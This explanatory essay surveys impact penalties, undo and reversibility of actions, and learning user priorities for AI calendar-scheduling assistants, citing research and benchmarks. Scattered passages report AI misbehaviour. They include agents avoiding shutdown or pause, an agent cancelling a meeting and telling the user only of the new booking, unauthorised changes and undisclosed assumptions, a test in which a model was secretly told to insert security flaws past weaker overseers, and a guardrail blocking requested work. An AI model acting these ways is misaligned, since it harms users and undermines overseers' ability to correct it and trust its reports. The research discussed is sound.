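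The future-tasks method only partly avoids the problem. Without a baseline, it gives a reward of 1 for accepting the invitation with the right to cancel and 0.67 for letting it lapse. But if the assistant can't cancel, accepting gets a lower reward than letting the invitation lapse, because the method counts calendars without regard to their value. With a baseline, the talk doesn't affect the calculation.

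Weighting the future tasks by their value to the user would fix the counting. The talk and the one-to-one, with values of 4 and 6, get weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and the weight of whichever one the user misses is multiplied by its recoverable share ρ. Going to the talk then scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, and going to the one-to-one scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. These are the earlier totals of 9.4 and 6.4 divided by ten, so the method is now the same as choosing the event that would cause the largest irrecoverable loss if missed. It also now needs the user's values, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

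### Whose option is it?

An assistant that saves the invitation and an agent that takes the sushi are both acting to keep something within reach that is about to disappear. But the specialist invited the user, while the sushi was on its way to somebody else, and a measure of what the agent can still reach doesn't include that difference. Removing the baseline to protect the talk would also give the assistant a reason to book the last place at a workshop, just in case, and leave a colleague without one.

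*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) proposes counting other people's future returns instead of the agent's own abilities. When the agent finishes, it receives its own reward plus a weighted average of the returns others can expect from then on. Taking the sushi lowers the diner's return, and losing the invitation lowers the user's, so neither case needs an inaction baseline.

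One version of Alamdari and colleagues' method penalises losses relative to the starting state without rewarding gains. In the Thursday example, the user could expect 9.4 while the invitation was open and 6.4 after it lapsed, so the assistant's penalty would be 3 times the weight on the user's interests. This seems the most suitable of these repairs for a calendar. However, the designer has to supply a probability distribution over what people value, and the researchers tested the idea only in grid worlds. They also note that an agent could still do harm and then just enough good to cancel it out.

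*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the system increases people's ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. The paper lists possible unwanted effects, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused, which are serious drawbacks in a method meant to keep people's options open.

### Leftover holds and half-finished moves

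Users sometimes want offsetting. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for opening the door but gives it no reason to close it, because by then the open door is part of the default.

Suppose a scheduling assistant places tentative holds on three afternoons to arrange one meeting. It should release the two it doesn't use, but the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to do so. Attainable utility preservation would even penalise the release, because freeing an afternoon increases what the assistant can do. The ordinary inaction baseline encourages the release, but it may also encourage the assistant to cancel the meeting after collecting the reward for booking it.

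Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm. Some tasks also have no clear end point, and an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being switched off. They propose using a causal model to separate the consequences of the finished task, which the agent should leave alone, from by-products that it may undo. That would treat the meeting and the leftover holds correctly, but they leave the problem open for tasks without a distinct goal.

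Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, where inaction means a crash. An assistant that already runs someone's calendar faces a milder version of this problem, because inaction means unanswered invitations and missed deadlines.

A designer could define the default as placing a tentative hold on every new invitation. In the toy calendar, letting the talk lapse would then carry a relative-reachability penalty of 0.33. But this default would encourage the assistant to hold hours for invitations the user doesn't want, and it departs from the original idea that the baseline is what happens if the agent doesn't intervene.

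Accounting for delayed effects raises a similar difficulty. Both stepwise methods simulate what follows if the agent acts once and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent judged this way can plan a jump but not the landing. Rescheduling a meeting often takes two steps, cancelling the old time and booking the new one, and the simulation would include only the cancellation. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual plan instead.

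Other people's behaviour makes the comparison even less certain. A colleague may or may not cancel tomorrow, and a small change in the assistant's email could change who replies first. If we compare one actual future with one imagined future, we would attribute some of that chance variation to the assistant. Lindner and colleagues suggest using Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, but they knew of no working version.

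### How heavy should the penalty be?

An agent causes side effects if the penalty's weight, λ, is too low and does nothing if it is too high. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, an agent with λ above 1 never finished the task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the agent's ability to achieve anything else. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the agent from inaction to harm.

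Sometimes no penalty weight λ works. In the toy calendar, attainable utility preservation gives the same penalty of 0.5 to accepting the talk with free cancellation and to making a one-to-one booking that the assistant can't cancel. If both earn the same task reward, any λ that permits one also permits the other. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in a chemical plant. If the penalty is on the total mass of waste, the plant may choose a process that produces less waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste that is harmless.

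They also suggest using a large penalty as a signal that the agent should ask a person. That would help with a non-refundable booking but not with the specialist's invitation, because letting the invitation lapse has a penalty of zero and so would never trigger a question.

### Language-model agents

Exact versions of these measures don't scale to real calendars. If each of 40 working hours can hold any one of ten things, there are 10⁴⁰ possible calendars, and relative reachability compares every pair of states. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that existing impact measures require the agent to observe the state of its environment, which it can't fully do in open-ended settings. For example, an assistant can't observe what the specialist will do next year.

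Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the state space by replacing the Q-values in attainable utility preservation with scores from other language models. Each of these overseers scores every proposed action and a cautious baseline action a₀. The agent then picks the action with the largest

U(s, a) − λₜ × Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own estimate of the action's usefulness and qᵢ is the score from overseer i. Nobody has to choose the weight in advance, because it changes after every decision:

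λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

Here ℓₜ is the observed loss, from 0 to 1, α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η is the step size. The weight rises after harmful actions and falls after harmless ones. If the baseline action is always harmless and every other action has a positive penalty, the average loss converges to at most α.

The test used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, and half the time it received secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten overseers running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored the patches. The baseline was the patch written with the least effort.

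| Setting | Flawed patches chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but performance fell considerably. With a target of 5%, the agent solved about half as many problems as it did without a penalty, and only slightly more than if it had always used the baseline patch. Performance fell less in a text-based adventure game, where a 10% target cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49.

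Overman and Bayati also compared their adaptive method with a fixed weight λ in a grid world where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. In a 70-step summer run, the fixed-weight agent did more harm than the adaptive one (88 against 61). In winter it did less harm (19 against 55), but it once stood still for 33 steps and visited only 19 squares, while the adaptive agent visited 36. An adjustable weight might similarly help an assistant handle both busy and quiet weeks.

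In the Thursday conflict, however, doing nothing does not meet the requirement that the baseline a₀ be harmless, because a valuable invitation can lapse. Suppose the designer counts each such lapse as a loss of 1. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, every lapse raises λ by 0.285, which pushes the assistant further towards doing nothing and so causes more lapses. Once the assistant always does nothing, λ keeps rising for as long as more than 5% of its decisions lead to a loss. A tentative hold would be a better baseline where the organiser allows one. In the coding tests, four ways of choosing a₀ all gave results close to the target, but those results may not apply to invitations that expire.

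Some recent methods penalise harm directly. *LCO* (2026) describes an agent as maximising a proxy for the user's goal minus a penalty for side effects at each step. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents do favours for one another that can harm an absent team. A penalty for this harm reduced its rate among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours granted fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The agents became safer partly by helping less, as in the coding experiment.

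*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much weight models give to side effects when no penalty is added. It shows a model an animal in its path and the price of avoiding it, then records whether the model pays. Every model tested ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, so a single weight for all harm would describe their behaviour poorly.

Agents do cause some side effects that an impact penalty would register. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a recurring team meeting to free a room for a client meeting, and told the user only about the new booking. If the agent had done nothing, the team meeting would have stayed on the calendar. A designer could also use a tool-by-tool score of whether an action can be undone, like the one in *POLAR* (2026), to catch such a cancellation before it happens.

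Even reading something can remove an option. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether agents avoid reading something when doing so makes a later change impossible. A calendar would have this problem if opening an offer made it expire soon afterward.

Tests for office assistants mostly look for unwanted actions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks and found changes the user hadn't authorised in 15.2% of runs, such as cancelling a whole series when the user asked to cancel one meeting. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and the model should have asked first. The check compares successful changes with a list of permitted ones, so it can't detect opportunities lost through inaction. It wouldn't flag an assistant that let the specialist's invitation lapse while it did something else correctly.

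## Which scheduling actions can be undone?

A user who on Monday asks an assistant to book dinner and changes their mind on Tuesday wants the assistant to put everything back as it was. How much the assistant can undo depends on what it has already done.

| Action | What undoing restores | Until when | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | Everything | It goes out | None |
| Tentative hold | The free slot, but not requests that went elsewhere in the meantime | The hold expires | Any fee for the hold |
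| Invitation | The free hour in each calendar, but not what guests turned down for it | The event starts | Guests' time and some goodwill |
| Refundable booking | The money and the free hour | The refund deadline | Sometimes a fee |
| Non-refundable booking | Only the free hour | The event starts | The full price |
| Cancellation | The old place, if nobody has taken it | Somebody takes it | Any rise in price, or a place in the queue |
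| Message to a third party | Nothing, though a correction can follow | – | The reader's time, perhaps some trust |

These are typical cases, and a provider's terms can change most of them.

A tentative hold and a refundable booking can both be cancelled before a deadline, but if nobody acts by then, the hold lapses and the booking becomes a purchase. If the assistant crashes the night before the deadline, for example, the user loses a restaurant table that was on hold but has to pay for a hotel room that was refundable.

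### Cancelling can be harder to undo than booking

A user can undo a booking if they have the right to cancel it, but can undo a cancellation only if the place is still available. Suppose other patients take a clinic's cancelled appointments after four hours on average, and an appointment that is still open is equally likely to be taken in any hour. The chance of getting the appointment back is then 78% after one hour, 37% after four and close to zero by the next day. If the clinic keeps a waiting list, the appointment may be gone within seconds. Even if the place is still available, it may cost more than before, as airline seats often do.

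The order of steps matters when an assistant moves an appointment. If it cancels the old time first and the new one falls through, the user has neither. The worst likely outcome of booking the new time first is that the user briefly holds two appointments and has to cancel one. When a clinic allows each patient only one appointment, the assistant can ask the clinic to move it in a single step.

### Costs that planning can't remove

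Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions change nothing outside the agent, such as searching for a venue.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. The agent can delete a guest list it has drafted.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
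- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. A settled payment is an example.

In their event-planning tests, sending invitations and booking a venue are compensable, while paying a deposit is irreversible.

In one test, the user switches from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent a proposal for the dinner. The agent can't unsend that proposal. Zhai and colleagues conclude that such losses depend on the available actions and that a better planner or language model can't reduce them. Designers can reduce them by changing the tools, for instance by adding a way to cancel, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of the process.

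This is true almost by definition, because Zhai and colleagues define a compensable action as one that the agent can't exactly undo. It also applies only after the agent has acted. Before then, planning matters a great deal, since an assistant that waits for the guests' answers before paying a deposit may avoid the loss altogether. Zhai and colleagues also claim that if half of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, at least half of its actions will on average cause unavoidable losses. That doesn't follow, because an agent may use some tools far more than others. An assistant could run forty searches and make one booking.

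They also propose a rule for when a user changes their mind. The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes that action and everything after it as far as possible, and keeps everything before it. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, the results scored 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 when the agent started over. The rule discarded an average of 0.8 completed steps per run, while starting over discarded 11.4.

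The figure is low largely because of the set-up. The user's change always came right after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so there was only one such action to undo. In a real calendar, the rule could lead an assistant to cancel bookings unnecessarily. If the assistant books Thursday's dinner and then Friday's dentist appointment, and the user changes the dinner, an assistant following the rule would cancel the dentist appointment too. An assistant should first check which later bookings depend on the one that changed.

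### What the tools' own labels leave out

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is hard to recover from if undoing its effects takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. It is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the user already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Cancelling a clinic appointment is not restorable once another patient has the slot, because the user can't take it back without someone's help.

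The two classifications differ on invitations. Zhai and colleagues call them compensable. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards, so an invitation to a client would be irreversible. But they ignore notifications that are only incidental to an action and consider whether the agent can reverse the underlying change. Moving a meeting could therefore count as restorable even though six people received an email about it. Waghmare and Sufi accept that the line between intended and incidental delivery needs clearer guidance.

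Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software. They judged that 333 have no effect and labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible.

The protocol also lets a tool's developer attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these hints with their own labels for 481 tools. The hints differed from the labels for 118 tools, about one in four, and were stricter for 85 of them and more lenient for 33. No combination of hints means "compensable", so the hints can't describe a booking that the user may cancel for a fee.

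The new labels are also uncertain, so these disagreements don't show that the hints are wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted the labels with help from AI. Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of those ratings matched the labels, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. A designer should probably treat any such label as a first guess.

The finer classes also didn't reduce the number of questions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and counted how often different rules would have stopped the agent for approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their own guard would have stopped it 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule requiring approval before every change.

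The guard did better against attacks. In 29 runs where an attack succeeded and the responsible action was identifiable, the guard would have stopped that action every time, compared with 18 times for the simple rule. It caught the other 11 because it treats visits to web pages as possible leaks, which has little to do with whether the agent can undo a booking.

Waghmare and Sufi's tests of undo are more useful for calendars. When somebody else edited a file after the agent did, restoring the agent's saved copy erased that person's work every time. Merging the versions preserved the later edit if it was in a different paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

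Restoring a saved copy of a calendar event can erase changes that other people have made since. Suppose an assistant moves a meeting, and a colleague then adds an agenda and books a larger room. If the assistant restores its saved copy, the agenda and the new room disappear. It should instead check that nobody else has changed the time since the move, and then restore only the time.

### Looking for a way back before acting

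The guardrail in *POLAR* searches for an undo sequence before the agent changes anything. For each tool, a person lists which other tools can reverse or compensate for its effects. Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensating step scores lower the more it leaves unrecovered, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the guardrail blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

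The score for a compensating step is the author's confidence in the entry times the share the step recovers. With a confidence of 0.95, a step that loses 10% scores 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20% scores 0.76 and fails. Only the lowest-scoring step in a sequence counts, so a sequence with five 10% losses passes just as a sequence with one does.

In the airline tests, no tool exactly reverses a cancellation, since booking again creates a new reservation. Cancellations and flight changes were among the actions the guardrail blocked most often. But the guardrail doesn't fully simulate the state after an action, so it can't account for someone else taking the seat.

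The guardrail raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task domain. On airline tasks, scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 on a 0-to-1 scale for the four weakest of six agents and fell for the two strongest. On retail tasks, the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213, probably because the guardrail blocked returns and exchanges that customers had asked for.

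The search may not have caused the airline gains. In the same set of tests, the full version gained 0.080 on airline tasks, while a version that blocked nearly every change because it had no usable undo entries gained 0.087. Refusing to act may simply have helped weak agents that were often wrong. This approach would work badly for a real calendar assistant, because users often want actions that are hard to reverse, such as canceling a dentist appointment.

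### Acting on half of the records

Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things such as cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva when two reservations were under that name. They varied how much the search revealed about the second reservation and recorded how often the agent went ahead with an irreversible action.

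| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|
| One match, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both | 20% | 0% |

The three models in the last column were the newest Claude and GPT models available to Zhao and colleagues in October 2026. When the count showed a second record, the models always opened it and then didn't act. When the search gave no sign of a second record, they acted about as often as when only one record existed. Better reasoning can't fix this because, as Zhao and colleagues prove, an agent whose searches return the same results in both situations is equally likely in each to act before asking its first question.

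A stricter search tool can prevent agents from changing the wrong record. In a simulated shop, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one making the request. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. Requiring a matching street address eliminated these errors. The agents completed 66.5% of the tasks with this search, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The simulated users knew their address and gave it truthfully. A calendar search could similarly require a date or an organiser before it returns a meeting to cancel.

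A user's statements also affect how carefully agents check. In another task, the user asks the agent to delete a calendar called "Team Offsite" and says it has no events, when it has one. Zhao and colleagues ran 16 tasks of this kind with 27 earlier agents that reliably acted when the user's statement was true. If the search result gave the number of items, the agents went ahead in 28% of runs when the user's statement was false. They went ahead in 67% when the user made no statement. The statement seems to have given them something to check.

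Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent may act on an uncertain assumption if it tells the user while there is still time to undo the action. To test this, they gave 13 of the earlier agents a reversible version of the action and a tool to restore the record. When a request named one clear record and then an ambiguous one, four of them acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often than before.

Acting more often is reasonable if the agent tells the user what it assumed, but most users weren't told. Twelve agents acted after seeing that two reservations matched, and 11 of them mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs. A user who doesn't know about the second reservation has no reason to press undo before the deadline. The test didn't include the newest models, which may do better.

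### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones. They should prefer steps that are easy to reverse, and steps they can reverse themselves over ones the user would have to reverse. For example, an assistant asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, models should save the current state where possible and prepare in case the plan fails or the system shuts down.

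For longer tasks, the document has the assistant and the user first agree on what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask, so the user doesn't have to approve every action. In one example, when a user asks for a business trip to London, the assistant lists the flights, the hotel, a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours, asks once whether this is right, and then makes all the bookings. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm too many trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically.

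The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 also warns against asking more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks, and against taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when a user has asked for them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says the company puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming.

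Both companies want fewer trivial questions and more care with irreversible steps, but OpenAI's rules are more specific about everyday purchases. An assistant that follows them can buy a non-refundable ticket if the ticket fits the agreed budget and plan. Anthropic's warning about severe or irreversible harm seems aimed at much worse outcomes than a lost fare, so it gives little guidance on when Claude should confirm a booking.

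OpenAI's examples of side effects are all actions an assistant takes, such as buying tickets, sending emails and deleting files. They don't include letting an invitation lapse, but that could be covered by a more general instruction to minimise irreversible costs from misunderstandings when the user's goals are unclear.

### Holds and what they cost

A hold gives the assistant the option to put off an irreversible step, but somebody has to pay for that option. In the trade fair example, a hold was worth a fee of up to 40.

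If the organiser deducts the fee from the price when the user books, the user loses it only if the client stays away, which has a 40% chance. A fee of 40 then costs 16 on average, and the hold is worth buying for any fee below 100. At 100, the user would lose as much as if they had booked immediately and not gone.

Holding extra time slots for one meeting quickly becomes wasteful. Suppose a meeting with an outside guest is worth 10 to the user, and each slot the assistant offers has an independent 60% chance of suiting the guest. The user can expect 6 from one held slot, 8.4 from two, 9.4 from three and 9.7 from four. If each hold loses the user 0.5 because other requests can't use the slot in the meantime, the assistant should stop at three.

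The bid price is a guide to the loss from holding the user's own hours. When an assistant holds a shared meeting room or a restaurant table, the loss falls on other people. An assistant that counts only its user's interests will treat such holds as harmless and place too many of them. OpenAI's instruction to disrupt non-users as little as possible is a reason to count other people's loss too, though it doesn't include a way to measure that loss. At the least, each hold should expire on its own, so that the hour becomes available again even if the assistant stops working.

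Holds also take up the user's attention if each one prompts an approval request and then a reminder before it expires. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, even the simple rule asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, an assistant that handled 20 tasks a day would interrupt its user about 31 times, and the user might well stop reading the questions. Agreeing on limits in advance could avoid this. For example, the user could let the assistant hold up to three time slots per meeting and spend up to 20 on fees, provided it releases any slots it doesn't need by Wednesday evening.

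## How can an assistant learn priorities from past decisions?

Limits agreed in advance determine how much an assistant may spend and how many hours it may hold, but the assistant can't infer from them whether this user would give up the one-to-one for the talk. Few people would write a rule for every such conflict, but most have settled similar ones before, and researchers have been trying to learn people's preferences from their calendars since the early 1990s.

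### Calendar learners since 1991

Tom Mitchell and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the Calendar Apprentice, which a secretary began using in June 1991 to manage a faculty member's meetings. For each new event, it suggested a location, duration, start time and day of the week. The secretary could keep or change these suggestions, and the program learned from the final entries. Every night it used the latest 180 events to build a decision tree, a series of questions about features such as the attendees' positions, and then turned the tree into rules.

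Blum (1997), in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, tried a different method on the program's data, which covered 1,685 events from Mitchell's calendar and 554 from a second user's. The method uses many simple predictors. Each covers a pair of facts, such as "this is a meeting" and "the attendee is a graduate student", and predicts whatever happened most often in the last five events where both were true. After a wrong overall prediction, the algorithm halves the weight of the predictors that were wrong and multiplies the weight of those that were right by 1.5.

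Averaged over the four things to predict, this method was right 63% of the time for Mitchell and 62% for the second user, compared with 53% and 43% for the Calendar Apprentice. Some of the gain came from learning immediately. When Blum let the method update only once a day, its accuracy fell to 59% and 56%. Accuracy also dipped around the start of each semester, when the user's habits changed.

Neither program had to choose between two meetings. Oh and Smith (2005), in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*, came closer by studying *bumping*, where a user cancels or moves an existing meeting to make room for a new one. After 10 to 15 examples, their best learning algorithms picked the same meeting to bump as the user in about 90% of test cases. But the users were simulated and always bumped the meeting that scored highest on a fixed hidden formula, so the test shows that a program can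 recover a consistent rule if the user has one.

The same agent also learned which times of day a user likes. Oh and Smith gave less weight to times the user proposed when the calendar was fuller, because the times they like best may already be taken. If 80% of the calendar is full, a proposed time counts as only 0.2 of a vote.

PTIME, an assistant from the research institute SRI International, collected richer evidence. A user typed a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", and PTIME typically offered ten complete schedules, some of which moved existing events. It learned from the schedule the user picked and the ones they passed over. A user who picks a schedule with the one-to-one on Friday shows that the meeting can move, while a plain refusal would not show this. In *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues scored schedules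 with a formula that accounts for interactions between pairs of criteria, so it can represent a user who would accept an early start or a distant room, but not both.

*Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) looks back critically on the six-year PTIME project. The team mostly measured whether learning improved performance in controlled tests, and paid too little attention to whether people found the assistant useful.

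*Learning User Preferences and Understanding Calendar Contexts for Event Scheduling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses far more data, with 593,207 events from the Google calendars of 859 people. Its neural network takes an event's title and length, the user's identity and the rest of the week's calendar, and predicts which of the week's 168 hours the event will start in. The network's top prediction was right 6.0% of the time, compared with about 4.5% for the best simpler method and 0.6% for a random guess. The right hour was among its top five predictions 21.6% of the time. These figures probably understate how useful the suggestions are, since a user may be equally happy with several hours.

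When events overlapped, Kim and colleagues kept only one, which removed the cases that could have shown the user's priorities. Many calendars have the same gap because they contain few of the requests the user declined. To learn from conflicts, an assistant therefore has to keep a record of declined invitations too.

### What a choice reveals

Suppose the assistant does have such a record, and the user tends to avoid the larger irrecoverable loss but isn't perfectly consistent. A standard model of this kind, called a *logit* model, gives the probability that the user chooses request i:

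P(i) = exp(β vᵢ(1 − ρᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(β vⱼ(1 − ρⱼ))

The number β (beta) measures how consistent the user's choices are. If it is 0, the user chooses at random, and if it is very large, the user almost always picks the request with the largest irrecoverable loss. With β = 1, a user facing losses of 3.6 for the talk and 0.6 for the one-to-one picks the talk about 95% of the time.

The value v and the recoverable share ρ appear in this formula only as the product v(1 − ρ). A one-to-one worth 6 with a ρ of 0.9, meaning the user can mostly make it up later, leads to the same choices as one worth 0.6 that the user can't make up at all. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. Two explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

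So a user who picks the talk reveals rather little about its value. If ρ is 0.1 for the talk and 0.9 for the meeting, a consistent user picks the talk whenever

0.9 × v(talk) > 0.1 × v(meeting)

The choice therefore shows only that the talk is worth more than about 0.11 times as much as the one-to-one. If the one-to-one is worth 6, the talk could be worth anything above 0.67. Oh and Smith assume that when a user cancels one meeting for another, the new one matters more to the user. A learner that makes this assumption and ignores recurrence will rank the talk above the one-to-one, even though the one-to-one is worth 50% more.

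This mistake is harmless while new conflicts resemble the old ones, because scores fitted to past choices already include recoverability. But suppose the colleague is about to go on leave for three months, so the user can't make up this Thursday's one-to-one later. Missing it would now lose the full 6, yet the learner still scores it at 0.6 and sends the user to the talk. The mistake could also do harm if the user wants fewer meetings and asks which series to drop. The learner would put the one-to-one near the top of its list because the user so often skips it for other events, even though the user values the series highly.

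A learner can predict most of the user's decisions correctly and still fail in this way. In the earlier example with a new talk every Thursday, the user skips the one-to-one twice and attends it every third week. A learner that only counts how often each event gets the slot will choose the talk every time. It will match the user's own decisions in two weeks out of three, but the user will never meet the colleague again. If the learner's inputs included the number of weeks since the last one-to-one, it could match the user every time without separating v from ρ.

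The record of one person's choices is also short, since few people face twenty similar conflicts in a year. Even if the user picked the talk in 19 of 20 such conflicts, the best estimate of β times the difference in losses would be 2.9, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 5.0.

### Separating value from recoverability

To separate the two, an assistant needs evidence beyond repeated choices between the same two requests. For example, it might have seen the user choose between accepting various requests and keeping an hour free often enough to compare the losses on a common scale.

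The assistant may then find that the user can sometimes make up a missed event and sometimes can't, even when the events are of the same kind. Suppose the user's choices imply a loss of 0.6 for missing an ordinary one-to-one and 6 for missing the last one before a long leave. If the user can't make up the last one, its loss equals its full value, v = 6. If the ordinary meeting has the same value, then its ρ, the share of value the user can recover, is 1 − 0.6/6 = 0.9. But if the last one is worth 9 because there is more to discuss, and an ordinary one is still worth 6, the assistant will overestimate the ordinary meeting's value by half, though its estimate of ρ will rise only to 0.93.

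An assistant can also get ρ from another source, such as the recurrence rule or how often the user made up earlier missed meetings, and divide the fitted loss by 1 − ρ. For the one-to-one, this gives 0.6/0.1 = 6. The result is very sensitive to ρ when ρ is high. Assuming a ρ of 0.8 gives an inferred value of 3, while assuming 0.95 gives 12. But changing the talk's ρ from 0 to 0.2 raises its inferred value only from 3.6 to 4.5.

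In an ordinary week these errors cancel, because the assistant multiplies by the same 1 − ρ that it divided by. They matter when recoverability changes. An assistant that assumed a recoverability of 0.95 would estimate the loss from missing the last one-to-one before the leave at 12 instead of 6, and would protect that meeting against almost everything.

A user's actions after cancelling something are perhaps the most useful evidence, because they involve a second choice. Suppose the user skips Thursday's one-to-one for the talk, then rebooks it for Friday in an hour with a bid price of 3. If the user chooses sensibly, the meeting must be worth at least 3 on Friday. If it was worth no less on Thursday, its value v is at least 3, and with a fitted loss of 0.6, ρ is at least 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. Thursday's choice alone would have suggested that the user cared little about the meeting.

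An assistant can also learn from how quickly the user rebooks a meeting. If the user finds a new time within minutes and it is only a day later, the meeting probably loses little by moving. A long search suggests that the user wants the meeting but can't easily reschedule it. If the user never rebooks, the evidence is ambiguous, because the meeting may have been worth little, there may have been no free hour, or next week's session may have covered the same business.

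Oh and Smith assume that their agent can see whether the user moved or cancelled a bumped meeting, so it would have had some of this evidence, but their learning experiment used only the features of the meetings themselves.

### A simulated year of conflicts

CalConflictBench, the source of the case where two language models disagreed about a doctor's appointment, tests whether a model can work out a user's priorities over a year. Li and colleagues interviewed people in various jobs and studied real calendars. For each job, they then listed the usual meetings and common reasons for conflicts. They also wrote a set of weighted priority rules for each job, for example about deadlines or managing people, which the model never sees.

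A program generates a year of regular events for a synthetic user in one of these jobs and then adds the conflicts. It picks a regular event and decides whether that event should win. If so, it adds competitors that are plausible but weaker under the rules. If not, it adds one stronger competitor and several weaker ones. Two people check each conflict independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

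The test covered ten synthetic users from two organisations, with 104 decisions each, although the stated rate of one sampled decision a week would give only 52. In the main test, each conflict had five overlapping events. The model received the organisation chart and the user's decisions in the previous 20 conflicts, then had to rank the five events and accept exactly one, so random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time.

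| Model | Wrong choices over the year | Change in error rate, first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35% | −9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | 35% | −16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | −9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 41% | −12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45% | +3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | +3% |

The last column shows relative change, so −9% could mean a fall from 37% to about 34%. Many of the errors were not close. GPT-5's average ranking score implies that when it chose the wrong event, it had ranked the right one about third out of five.

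Li and colleagues conclude that current models can't refine their picture of a user over time. That seems too strong, because the test gave the models little chance to do so. Each decision was a fresh request with at most 20 past conflicts attached, so a model's available history stopped growing after the twentieth decision. Even within that limit, though, more history didn't reliably help. The results for Qwen3-8B, another small model, showed no clear trend when the researchers varied the number of past conflicts between 1 and 20.

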